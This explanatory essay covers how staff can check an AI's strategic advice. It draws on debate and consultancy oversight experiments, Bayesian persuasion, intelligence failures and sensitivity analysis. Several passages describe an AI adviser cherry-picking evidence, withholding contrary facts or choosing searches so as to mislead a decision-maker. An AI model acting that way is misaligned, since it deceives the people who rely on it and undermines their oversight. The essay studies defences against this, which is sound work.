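Burdea and colleagues tested Glazer and Rubinstein's two models on 192 students. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and told a receiver the values, truthfully or not. The receiver earned a point for accepting a hand worth at least 11 or rejecting a weaker one, while the sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted. The receiver chose which card to see in half the sessions, and the sender chose in the rest.

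Senders with weak hands told the truth only about 20 per cent of the time. When they could choose which card to show, they showed the higher one 96 per cent of the time. Receivers who could choose which card to check were less systematic and checked the higher claim 65 per cent of the time. Receivers averaged 0.782 points a round when they chose the card and 0.767 when they didn't, which was not a significant difference. Rejecting every hand would have earned 0.562.

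Receivers would have gained more from a stricter rule for accepting than from choosing which card to check. When the sender chose the card, a receiver would have averaged 0.822 by accepting only if the sender claimed a good hand and showed at least a 7. When the receiver chose, the best simple rule would have earned 0.848. Under that rule, the receiver checked the higher of the claimed cards and accepted only if the claim was true, the card was at least a 7 and the sender claimed a good hand. About 90 per cent of the hands in which a receiver caught a false claim were weak, so one lie was a good reason to reject. But the players knew exactly what their opponents wanted, and a prime minister can't know that about an AI.

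### Advisers with verified quotations

Researchers who study how to supervise AI systems have run experiments closer to the gas brief. In a set-up they call consultancy, a single adviser has read a short story, and a judge who has not read it must choose between two answers to a question about it. The adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time by design. Software marks every quotation that matches the story, so the judge knows which quotations are genuine.

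In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used human advisers, many of them from a university debating team. Judges picked the right answer in 74 per cent of 96 sessions. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40 per cent of the time. In 52 per cent of their errors, the judges had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser.

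These advisers revealed 5.8 per cent of the story on average. When two advisers argued for opposite answers, they revealed only 3.5 per cent between them, but judges were right 84 per cent of the time, so the problem was not a shortage of quotations.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4, a leading model at the time, as the adviser, and it was bad at deceiving judges. They rejected its wrong answers 87 per cent of the time, more often than they accepted its right ones (74 per cent). A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a newer version of GPT-4 and made it more persuasive by generating 16 drafts of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. Human judges were wrong in 22 per cent of consultancies and 12 per cent of debates.

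In 74 per cent of the errors in consultancy, the judge failed to get the key evidence from the adviser. The adviser quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. When judges asked for contrary passages, they often got none and could not tell whether the adviser was withholding evidence or had none to withhold. Only 14 per cent of the errors involved a judge going along with an adviser that had offered no plausible evidence.

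In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate. The judges did best when they saw only the quotations, worse when they also saw the adviser's arguments, and worst when they saw arguments alone. Staff therefore have a reason to study the AI's evidence before reading its arguments.

Both experiments forced the adviser to be wrong half the time, which is not true of most real advisers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that when the adviser could choose its own answer, AI judges were equally convinced whether it chose rightly or wrongly. Relying on such a judge is therefore no more accurate than relying on the adviser alone.

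These models are all old now, and newer ones may argue better for either side. Anyone could also have answered the test questions by reading the whole story, but no document contains the answer to whether the government should sign.

### Asking for the strongest contrary evidence

The easiest remedy is to ask the AI for the best case against its own advice. This may well work if the AI was one-sided by accident. But if it selected facts to bring about a particular outcome, the experience of Khan and colleagues' judges suggests that an answer of "no contrary evidence found" is little reason to believe that none exists.

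An AI may list the contrary evidence and still fail to weigh it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines AI judges that gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, although their instructions allowed them to call it inconclusive. When such a judge had to list the evidence on both sides first, it usually included the counterevidence and then ruled against it anyway. Staff should therefore use the AI's list but weigh the evidence themselves.

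A precise request works better than a general one. If staff ask for every dispute involving this seller since 2000, with the outcome of each, they can compare the answer with an outside source and notice a gap. The request also restores the conditions for unravelling, because staff know roughly what the AI should be able to show. A complete log of the documents the AI opened would serve the same purpose.

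### A second adviser with opposed aims

Suppose a second AI looks at the same ten indicators and reports four against signing whenever it can find them. If both AIs find their four, between four and six indicators favour signing. This outcome is equally likely whether signing is right or wrong, so the prime minister is back at even odds. If the second AI can't find four, at least seven indicators favour signing, and the probability that signing is right rises to 87 per cent. The first AI's facts are strong evidence only when a capable opponent has searched for contrary facts and found too few.

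Experiments support this remedy, but not uniformly. With Michael and colleagues' human advisers, judges were right 84 per cent of the time when they heard two opposed advisers and 74 per cent when they heard only one. With GPT-4 as the adviser, the figures were 78 and 80 per cent, which is not a significant difference. A weak opponent can also give false reassurance. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the most common cause of error was a poor choice of quotations by the adviser with the right answer, which contributed to 67 per cent of the errors.

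The two advisers may not need to answer each other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Arnesen and colleagues tested a "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a separate case for each answer, and found it the strongest alternative to debate that they tried. For the gas decision, staff could ask one AI to argue for signing and another to argue for waiting, without letting either see the other's brief. Debates that go through an argument step by step are a more elaborate version of the same idea.

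The second AI needs access to the same documents as the first, and it should not share the first one's mistakes. The choice of sides also matters, because if one AI has to defend signing and the other waiting, neither has a reason to mention a third option, such as a two-year contract.

### Searches the adviser does not control

An adviser that reports everything it finds can still mislead by choosing where to look. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* describes a prosecutor who can decide how to conduct an investigation but must by law report the full result. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30 per cent of cases.

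The prosecutor instead designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in every seven innocent ones. This incriminates 60 per cent of defendants. Exactly half of those incriminated are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The judge understands how the investigation works but still has no better option.

An AI that wants the government to sign doesn't need to know whether signing is right, just as the prosecutor doesn't need to know who is guilty. It could choose searches that tend to produce alarming results, then report every result faithfully. More complete reporting would not help, so someone else has to choose some of the searches.

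A single independent check can be more informative than the AI's four selected facts. Suppose staff know which ten indicators exist and randomly pick one of the six that the AI left out to examine. If that indicator favours signing, the probability that signing is right rises from 60 to 77 per cent; otherwise it falls to 54 per cent.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use independent checks to decide when to accept an AI's claim. Only checks with a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim count as evidence, whatever the AI says. For example, suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule meets all 50 of its requirements. If the organiser checks one requirement at random, a faulty schedule has at least a 1 in 50 chance of failing. The organiser accepts the claim only after the schedule has passed enough of these checks to make a false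 acceptance sufficiently unlikely. This guarantee needs no assumption about the AI's aims, and it allows for human error if there is a known limit on how often the checker makes mistakes.

The method is hard to apply to strategic advice. A schedule is free of conflicts if it meets every requirement on a known list, but no such list defines a good gas contract. Zhang and colleagues' simulations, which used AI systems in place of human checkers, gave mixed results. The checker rejected most of the wrong answers that the researchers had told an AI to defend. But in ordinary use, answers that passed without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

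Staff can still apply the principle by deciding what to look for before they open the brief. They might write down ten questions about the seller, the dispute and the alternatives, then either answer all ten themselves or make the AI report on every one. Whoever writes the questions should not have seen the AI's brief, because it would influence their view of which facts matter.

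## When have accurate reports led to a wrong judgment?

An adviser can report the facts accurately, choose them fairly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Intelligence agencies have done this several times. Because inquiries later opened many of their files, outsiders can compare what the analysts knew with what they concluded. In the five cases below, most of the important reports were true, but a mistaken assumption led to a wrong judgment.

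| Case | What was reported and true | What analysts concluded | Assumption that joined them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Soviet arms were pouring into Cuba, many of them for air and coastal defence | The Soviet Union was unlikely to send strategic missiles | Soviet leaders would not risk provoking the United States |
| Israel, 1973 | Egypt and Syria were massing troops | War was improbable | Egypt would not attack until it could strike deep inside Israel |
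| Iraq, 2002 | Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes | It was rebuilding its nuclear programme | The tubes were for enriching uranium |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Russia had massed more than 150,000 troops and meant to invade | Kyiv could fall within days | Ukraine would not or could not resist for long |
| Israel, 2023 | Hamas had a detailed plan for a mass attack and was training for it | It would not carry out the plan soon | Hamas was deterred and wanted calm |

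### Soviet missiles in Cuba

On 19 September 1962 American intelligence agencies approved an estimate called "The Military Buildup in Cuba". It concluded that the Soviet Union was arming Cuba mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. It added that basing medium-range missiles there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October an American spy plane photographed missile sites there.

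Sherman Kent, whose office drafted the estimate, argued in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that the analysts had not ignored any good evidence. In the six months before the photographs, observers on the ground had supplied more than a thousand reports. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be related to strategic missiles. Kent thought that only two or three of those should have made the analysts stop and think, and none of them had arrived by 19 September. The analysts also had good reason to doubt such reports, because aerial photographs had repeatedly proved ground observers wrong.

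Without direct evidence, the analysts reasoned from how Soviet leaders usually behaved. Those leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed they knew that Americans were angry about a communist government in Cuba. The analysts concluded that Moscow would not take the risk. Kent admitted that they went wrong because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

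In *The Perils of Analysis*, Smith (2007) argues that the weak point was the assumption that Moscow understood how Americans felt. Smith found no sign in Kent's article that anyone had challenged it. An "assumption check" would have raised the question, and might have led Washington to tell the Soviets plainly how it felt about Castro. Smith accepts that the check might not have changed the analysts' view of Khrushchev, but thinks it could have led them to state the assumption openly and qualify their prediction.

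However, the assumption that Smith picks out may have been largely true. Smith notes, citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis, that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and feared that it would invade Cuba. Khrushchev expected that working missiles would stop the Americans from acting once they found out. A check might therefore have confirmed that Moscow knew how hostile Washington was, and the estimate would still have been wrong. The error was in inferring that Moscow would avoid the danger because it knew about it.

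John McCone, the director of the CIA, did predict the missiles. He told senior officials on 10 August that the Soviets would take the risk, and he kept that view even though Kent disagreed and the first photographs showed no missiles. A president who read both opinions in September would have found no fact that settled the matter. According to Smith, some of those involved later wrote that McCone's arguments had not been convincing.

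Kent's article also helps explain why fact-checking could not have settled the question. Kent divides the statements in an estimate into indisputable facts, things that somebody knows but the analysts do not, and things that nobody knows yet. In the gas brief, the storage level is a fact. If the seller has already decided whether to cut supplies, somebody knows the answer but the analysts do not. If the seller has not decided, nobody knows yet. The Soviets had made their decision on the missiles months before September 1962, but the Americans had no way to look it up.

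### Egypt's conditions for war

Before 1973, Israeli military intelligence relied on a theory that became known as "the concept". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel and hold off the Israeli air force, and Syria would not attack without Egypt.

The theory had a sound basis, because well-placed sources had reported that Egypt's leaders thought this way. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war with the weapons Egypt had. Its army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land where its anti-aircraft missiles could threaten Israeli aircraft. That plan did not require Egypt to reach Israel's airfields.

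On 5 October 1973, Israeli military intelligence described the Egyptian deployment along the Suez Canal and acknowledged that it looked like preparation to attack. It still rated the probability of war as low, because it saw no change in how Egypt judged the balance of forces. Egypt and Syria attacked the next day. The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, blamed the intelligence service's stubborn attachment to "the concept", its assumption about the conditions under which Egypt would go to war.

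An official who checked the concept's sources in 1973 would have found real reports from people in a position to know. To find the error, the official would also have had to ask whether Egypt's leaders still thought that way, and even that might not have been enough, because Sadat was hiding the change. The gas brief's assumption that the seller will cut supplies only if the dispute escalates could become outdated in the same way. It may accurately describe the seller's past policy but not reflect a decision made last month.

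### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy, and American agencies obtained some. Analysts could measure the tubes' length, diameter and thickness themselves, so they didn't have to rely on a defector's word.

Most of the agencies behind the October 2002 estimate on Iraq concluded that the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought they were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed and considered artillery rockets more likely. After the invasion, investigators concluded the tubes had been for rockets.

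The measurements were right, so checking them would not have exposed the mistake, but checking the assumption about the tubes' purpose could have helped a great deal. Iraq had used tubes of the same alloy and diameter for rockets before, and international inspectors had seen them in the 1990s. Part of the case for centrifuges was that rockets didn't need such expensive, precisely made tubes, which a rocket engineer could have checked.

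The error about the tubes was therefore partly checkable. But a reader needed to know which experts to ask, because the agencies' experts disagreed. The Energy Department's specialists knew centrifuges, while army analysts who worked on conventional weapons wrongly advised that the tubes were unlikely to be for rockets. A prime minister's staff who consulted only the army would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

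### Ukraine's resistance

American and British agencies correctly warned for months before February 2022 that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. French intelligence also saw the troops, but it judged that conquering Ukraine would be too damaging for Russia and that the Kremlin had other options, General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022. Kent's analysts had made almost the same inference about Khrushchev. The Americans and British may also have had better sources on Russia's plans, so the disagreement may not have been only about how to interpret the build-up.

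American officials then made their own mistake by expecting that Kyiv could fall within days. Ukrainian forces held the city, and Russia withdrew from around it about five weeks after invading. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), told Congress in March 2022 that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight, and called that a bad assessment.

In early February, a reader of the American assessment could have confirmed its count of Russian troops from commercial satellite images. There is no comparable way to check a population's willingness to fight or an army's competence on the move. In Afghanistan six months earlier, American officials had made the opposite mistake when they expected the government's forces to hold out longer than they did. Correctly predicting whether Russia would attack was also poor evidence that officials could predict how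 the war would go, because the two questions depended on different knowledge.

### The "Jericho Wall" plan

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel. *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) gives Israeli figures of 1,200 people killed and 251 taken hostage.

Israeli intelligence knew for years that Hamas had a plan to overrun the army division that guards the Gaza border and attack Israeli territory. The Israelis called the plan "Jericho Wall". According to ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, Israeli intelligence found an early, more conceptual version in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022. Hamas fighters also held exercises to practise taking over bases and communities. Most of the senior officers who discussed the plan thought it was a guide for building up forces, not something Hamas was about to do.

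The plan went far beyond what the army was preparing for. In its Southern Command's most extreme scenario, several dozen attackers crossed at six to eight points. A Southern Command document from November 2022 gave one of its about sixty pages to a possible large attack above ground, which it called a "raid".

Officers discounted the plan because of what they believed about Hamas. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes a widespread assumption that Hamas was content to govern Gaza while its economy grew modestly. It compares Israeli leaders' attachment to this idea with the mistakes of 1973. The short war of May 2021 seemed to support this assumption. The Israeli army thought it had dealt Hamas a severe blow and destroyed much of its tunnel network. But Krämer reports that the army's later inquiry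 found the war had encouraged Hamas, which had won support in the region without facing a major ground operation.

A few people read the evidence correctly. According to testimony reported by ynet, two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them warned the border division's intelligence officer, who called it a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. When she warned again in late September 2023, he decided to discuss it after the autumn holidays.

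In November 2025 a committee led by Sami Turgeman, a retired major general, reported on the quality of the army's own investigations, after reviewing 25 of them and interviewing about 80 officials. Israel National News reported that the committee found the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence. According to the official summary, quoted in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* (Lappin, 2025), the available information "could and should have led to an alert". The committee named six main causes, including a mistaken view of the threat from Hamas, a failure to deal with "Jericho Wall" and poor decisions on the night before the attack.

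The information was good but incomplete. Hamas had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice, in 2022 and 2023, and ynet reports that Israeli intelligence missed this at the time. Hanauer and Connell add that officials had moved intelligence resources away from Gaza because they thought Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank mattered more. So the wrong assumption affected both what the agencies collected and how they interpreted it.

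Checking the premises would not have prevented the error, because the document was authentic and the exercises were real. In the weeks before the attack, the army even set up "red teams", groups whose job is to argue against the accepted view, to reconsider its assumption that Hamas was deterred. They reported at the end of September that Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas in Gaza, was acting pragmatically and did not want to escalate. Kent had been sceptical of red teams in 1964, and pointed out that telling people to think like the enemy does not mean they will succeed.

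This is a difficulty for Smith's argument that analysts should test their assumptions openly. The Israeli teams did so, though very late, and their answer would have reassured anyone who read it. The teams may have been poor, and even a better answer would have come only about a week before the attack. Either way, a prime minister who learns that a red team has examined the gas brief still needs to know what the team looked at and what would have changed its mind.

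Asking about the plan's history might have helped more, because a plan that someone keeps improving for years looks less like an exercise on paper. Some senior officers who reviewed it in the year before the war did not know that Israel had found its core in 2018. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says he learned of the plan only after the attack. Sources told ynet that commanders might have asked for more troops on the border if they had known that Hamas had been working on the plan for five or six years.

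Turgeman's committee found that the army had not adequately investigated how it handled the plan, and another retired major general, Roni Numa, took over that question. In July 2026 Israel National News reported Numa's first public remarks on the inquiry, which was still under way. Numa said the army had failed to understand plans that had been on its doorstep for nearly a decade. Numa was also shocked that people in some units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture. Even an accurate transcript can leave a reader unable to tell whether the speaker is boasting.

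Others doubt that intelligence was the main problem. Hanan Shai, a retired colonel, told Lappin that explaining the situation is the commander's responsibility, and blamed a doctrine that relied on deterring enemies instead of defeating them. Hanauer and Connell mostly blame political and military leaders who would not listen to their analysts, so a better-argued report might have changed nothing.

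### Two false premises

Other disasters began with a false statement that someone could have checked. An Iraqi defector code-named "Curveball" told German officials that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 relied heavily on his story, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the United Nations the following February. The defector admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

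American intelligence officers could not question Curveball before the war, and several people who dealt with the case had doubts. Satellite images of the site he described showed a wall across the route he said the vehicles used. The tubes existed and analysts misjudged their purpose, but the laboratories did not exist at all. Staff who insisted on interviewing the source, or compared his story with the images, had a good chance of exposing the story as false.

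A second, more recent case occurred on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, when American missiles hit a primary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while later press reports gave a figure of at least 123 children. The intended target was a Revolutionary Guard naval base next to the school. CNN, in a report carried by KSL as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, cited two people briefed on the preliminary findings who said the military had worked out the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency information.

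The false premise was that the building still belonged to the base, and a recent satellite image might have been enough to disprove it. The system that officers used to develop targets displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

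AI's part in the strike is less clear. The military was using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. In March officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. In September Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarises the Bloomberg report, but its headline gives AI as the only cause.

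Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). That could be true even if the military relied on AI too much. Software can work as intended on a ten-year-old target record, and it can produce targets faster than people can recheck them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Rechecking them at 15 minutes each would take more than 250 hours of work, which a large military could do in a day only if it had assigned people to the task.

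The official findings could settle some of this, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Investigators submitted them in April to Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. An official quoted by KEYT said the release was delayed because the failures went back years and needed further study. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were pressing the Pentagon to release the findings.

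In both the Curveball and Minab cases, someone had spotted the problem before the decision. A check is useful only if a bad result can stop or at least delay the decision. A prime minister who asks staff to verify the gas brief should therefore decide beforehand what happens if they find an outdated figure the evening before the signing.

### Hindsight and selective memory

Hindsight makes it easy to judge the analysts in these cases unfairly. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, and afterwards asked them to recall their estimates. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, discusses such experiments in a book published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence.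 He concludes that analysts' judgments are neither as good as the analysts think nor as bad as others believe, and that knowing about the bias does little to remove it.

Suppose that one in five disputes like the gas dispute escalates. The embassy sends an alarming report before 80 per cent of the escalations, but also in 40 per cent of the disputes that don't escalate. After an alarming report, the chance of escalation is only one in three. If the dispute then escalates, an inquiry will find the report and ask why nobody acted on it. It probably won't look at the other disputes that didn't escalate after a similar report.

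Kent made the same point about Cuba, where the many reports contained items "to support or destroy almost any hypothesis". The reporting was mixed in the other cases too. Egypt had mobilised before without attacking, experts disagreed about the tubes, and in Gaza the warnings conflicted with years of evidence that seemed to show Hamas wanted calm. Analysts who treat every alarming item as decisive will raise many false alarms. Kent thought that leaders would then either stop listening or panic and make a terrible decision.

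The dissents on Cuba, the tubes and Gaza all date from before the outcome, so the inquiries did not invent them in hindsight. But most questions have dissenters, and many of them turn out to be wrong and are forgotten. These dissents show that a better reading of the evidence was possible, but not that a busy leader could have recognised it.

People also remember failures much better than successes. Researchers scored 1,514 forecasts from a strategic intelligence unit's reports over about six years and found them very accurate. Events that the analysts called likely tended to happen, and most of those they called unlikely did not. The five failures described here prove that true premises can lead to a false conclusion, but they can't be used to estimate how often a well-sourced judgment is wrong.

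### Does collection or analysis fail more often?

Research on intelligence failures tends to blame the use of information more than its collection. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that in the best-known failures, the people who collected raw information seldom made the crucial mistakes, analysts sometimes did, and the leaders who used the analysts' work made them most often. Betts described a pattern in famous cases and did not calculate a failure rate for each stage.

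The CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran* (1984) is part of a study in which a panel of the agency's senior reviewers examined judgments that had preceded significant failures. The panel warned about "the hazards of single-outcome forecasting", which means predicting one result and neglecting the others. It found that the failed estimates typically concerned a break with the past, when precedent was a poor guide. Kent's analysts had also relied on precedent when they considered earlier Soviet caution.

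Such studies can't show how often collection and analysis fail in general, because they select cases that went wrong. Whether a failure is one of collection or analysis also depends partly on definition. Cuba can count as a failure of collection, because American agencies would not have needed to guess about the missiles if they had recruited someone in Khrushchev's circle. But McCone reached the right answer without such a source, so it can equally count as a failure of analysis.

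*Why Intelligence Fails*, Robert Jervis's book on Iran before the 1979 revolution and Iraq before the 2003 war, distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence failure". An estimate can turn out to be wrong, or analysts can do worse than they reasonably could have with what they had. Jervis thinks that American analysts made serious mistakes on Iraq, but that better work would have made them less certain and would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

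That would still have helped, because a leader who knows a judgment is uncertain can prepare for it to be wrong. Israel could have kept more troops on the Gaza border while continuing to believe that Hamas wanted calm. Similarly, a prime minister who thinks a supply cut is unlikely can buy extra gas storage before deciding to wait.

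## Which premises should be checked first?

The prime minister's staff could waste their week checking the gas brief, because most of its 200 claims could be wrong without changing the advice. Similarly, Israeli analysts in 1973 could have recounted every Egyptian tank without testing the assumption that misled them. Sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a conclusion changes when one of its inputs changes, can show staff which errors would matter before they start checking.

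### Flip points

On the AI's figures, waiting costs 80 + 80p units on average, where p is the chance of a cut. With the AI's p of 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8), waiting costs 112 on average and signing costs 100. The two options cost the same at p = 0.25, and below that the advice changes from signing to waiting.

Staff can find each input's flip point by keeping the other inputs at the AI's figures. The advice flips when the probability of escalation times 0.8 falls below 0.25, so the flip point for that probability is about 0.31. The plausible ranges in the table are invented. Real ones should come from people who have not read the brief, because a range from the AI would depend on the judgment staff want to test.

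| Input | AI's figure | Flip point | Plausible range | Could it flip the advice alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of escalation | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes |
| Chance of a cut, given escalation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 to 0.9 | No |
| Cost of waiting if there is a cut | 160 | 130 | 120 to 200 | Yes |
| Cost of waiting if supply holds | 80 | 60 | 75 to 85 | No |
| Cost of signing | 100 | 112 | 98 to 102 | No, if the seller keeps delivering |

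Most of the 200 factual claims affect the recommendation only by changing one of these inputs. If gas storage stood at 80 per cent rather than 70, a cut might cost 150 units instead of 160. That is still well above the flip point of 130, so staff can skip checking that claim.

A 12 per cent rise in the cost of signing would reverse the advice, a smaller change than any other input would need. A seller who can stop deliveries during a dispute could easily raise the cost that much. The linchpin assumption is therefore the one behind this figure, which staff would be least inclined to question because the price is in the contract.

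### What a check is worth

If a range includes the flip point, a check could change the decision, but the range doesn't show how much the prime minister would gain from it. Suppose the right probability of escalation is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chance, and staff can find out which. If it is 0.2, waiting has an expected loss of 92.8 units, which is 7.2 less than signing, so the prime minister waits. If it is 0.8, the prime minister signs, as the AI advised, and the check saves nothing. Finding out therefore saves 3.6 units on average.

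Now suppose the chance of a cut given escalation is either 0.7 or 0.9. Waiting costs 108 in the first case and 116 in the second, and signing is the better choice in both. Checking which figure is right therefore has no value, because the answer wouldn't change the decision.

The general formula for the value of learning an uncertain input X is:

V(X) = min E[C(d)] − E[min E[C(d) | X]]

Here C(d) is the cost of decision d, E is an average over whatever is still uncertain, and each "min" is the lowest expected cost among the possible decisions. The first term is the expected cost of deciding now, and the second is the expected cost of deciding after learning X, averaged over the values X might take. For escalation, the difference is 100 − (0.5 × 92.8 + 0.5 × 100) = 3.6.

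Statisticians call this quantity the expected value of partial perfect information. *Value of Information* (2017) explains that no research can be worth more than perfect information about everything. A prime minister who knew whether a cut was coming would sign if it was and wait otherwise, at an average cost of 88. That is 12 units less than signing now, so no checks on the chance of a cut can be worth more than 12.

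Real checks are also imperfect, and a slightly unreliable one can lose all its value. Say a panel of forecasters picks the right figure for the chance of escalation 80 per cent of the time. If it picks 0.2, the prime minister should allow for error and use 0.32. That is just above the flip point, so the prime minister signs no matter what the panel reports. The panel is worth consulting only if it is right more than 81 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent it is worth about 1.7 units.

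*Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) presents the value of partial information as a way to rank inputs. Staff with a deadline should also divide that value by the effort each check takes. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the contract lets the seller stop deliveries during a cut, and that the government would then pay 80 units for replacement gas on top of the contract. If the clause exists, signing would cost 132 on average, against 112 for waiting, so discovering it would save 20 units. The check is therefore worth a fifth of that, or 4 units. If it takes a lawyer half a day, it yields 8 units per day of work. A thorough check of escalation would yield 0.9 units per day if it took four days.

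Staff should recalculate after each result. If the lawyer finds that the seller can stop deliveries, waiting is cheaper by 20 units whatever the chance of a cut, and the four days spent on escalation would be wasted.

The ranking also doesn't account for the evidence each check gives about the AI's general accuracy. This is a reason to check some claims at random as well.

### Changing several inputs at once

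Testing inputs one at a time can make a recommendation look more robust than it is. Suppose the probability of escalation plausibly ranges from 0.35 to 0.65, and the probability of a cut given escalation ranges from 0.6 to 1. Lowering only the first to 0.35 reduces the expected loss from waiting to 102.4, and lowering only the second to 0.6 reduces it to 104. Neither change alters the recommendation, but making both reduces the loss to 96.8, and waiting becomes the better option. If each input is equally likely to be at either end of its range, learning both is worth 0.8 units, which a ranking of single checks would miss because learning either one alone is worth nothing.

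In *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) borrow a comparison for the problem: nobody can tell whether a scaffold of coupled stairs is safe by shaking one stair at a time.

Inputs can also *interact*, which means that the effect of one depends on the value of another. A clause that lets the seller stop deliveries makes no difference in a year without a cut but means a loss of 80 units in a year with one. A test that holds the chance of a cut fixed cannot show how much the clause matters when cuts become more likely.

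Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure the influence of each input while all of them vary. A computer first calculates the result for many combinations of inputs and records how widely it varies. The *first-order index* is the share of that variance due to one input by itself:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Y is the result, here the cost of waiting, and X is the input. The *total index* also includes every interaction that involves X. According to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022), the gap between an input's two indices measures its interactions with the other inputs. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) shows that the gap disappears only if the input's effect is added to the rest. The gas brief multiplies its two probabilities, so there is a gap.

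The earlier values were 0.2 or 0.8 for the probability of escalation and 0.7 or 0.9 for the probability of a cut given escalation. If all four combinations are equally likely, the probability of escalation by itself accounts for 94.4 per cent of the variance in the cost of waiting, the other probability for 4.1 per cent, and their interaction for 1.5 per cent. Escalation's total index, which includes the interaction, is therefore 95.9 per cent. In a brief with dozens of uncertain inputs, staff can use such figures to quickly identify which inputs to set aside.

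An input can have a high Sobol index and still not be worth checking. If escalation were the only uncertain input and could lie only between 0.4 and 0.6, it would account for all the variance in cost, yet signing would still be the best option across that range. Sobol indices measure how much an input affects the cost, but the prime minister needs to know whether it could change the decision. The simple version also requires the inputs to be independent, but in a gas crisis prices tend to jump when a dispute escalates.

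### Advice without numbers

Many strategic briefs contain no formula. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1993 to 1996, faced this problem with the agency's own papers. Jack Davis, another CIA veteran, writes in the introduction to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that MacEachin spent weekends reading published papers and found that about a third had no discernible argument for their judgments and another third had a flawed one.

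His remedy was *linchpin analysis*. Analysts name the "drivers", the main factors that will decide the outcome, then state the "linchpins", their assumptions about how each driver will behave. They also tell readers which changes would make another outcome more likely. In the gas brief, the seller's behaviour during a dispute is a driver, and continued delivery under the contract is a linchpin.

The *key assumptions check* turns this into a procedure that a small group can complete in a meeting. NATO's *AltA handbook* (2023) divides it into four steps. The group writes down the current line of reasoning, lists every assumption behind it, stated or unstated, and picks out those that must be true for the reasoning to hold. For each of these key assumptions, the group then asks how confident it is and why, what could undermine the assumption, whether the assumption may once have been true but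 is less so now, and how the plan would change if the assumption proved false.

The third step would eliminate the gas brief's assumption that no cut will happen without escalation, because signing looks even better if that assumption is false. The assumption about deliveries would remain.

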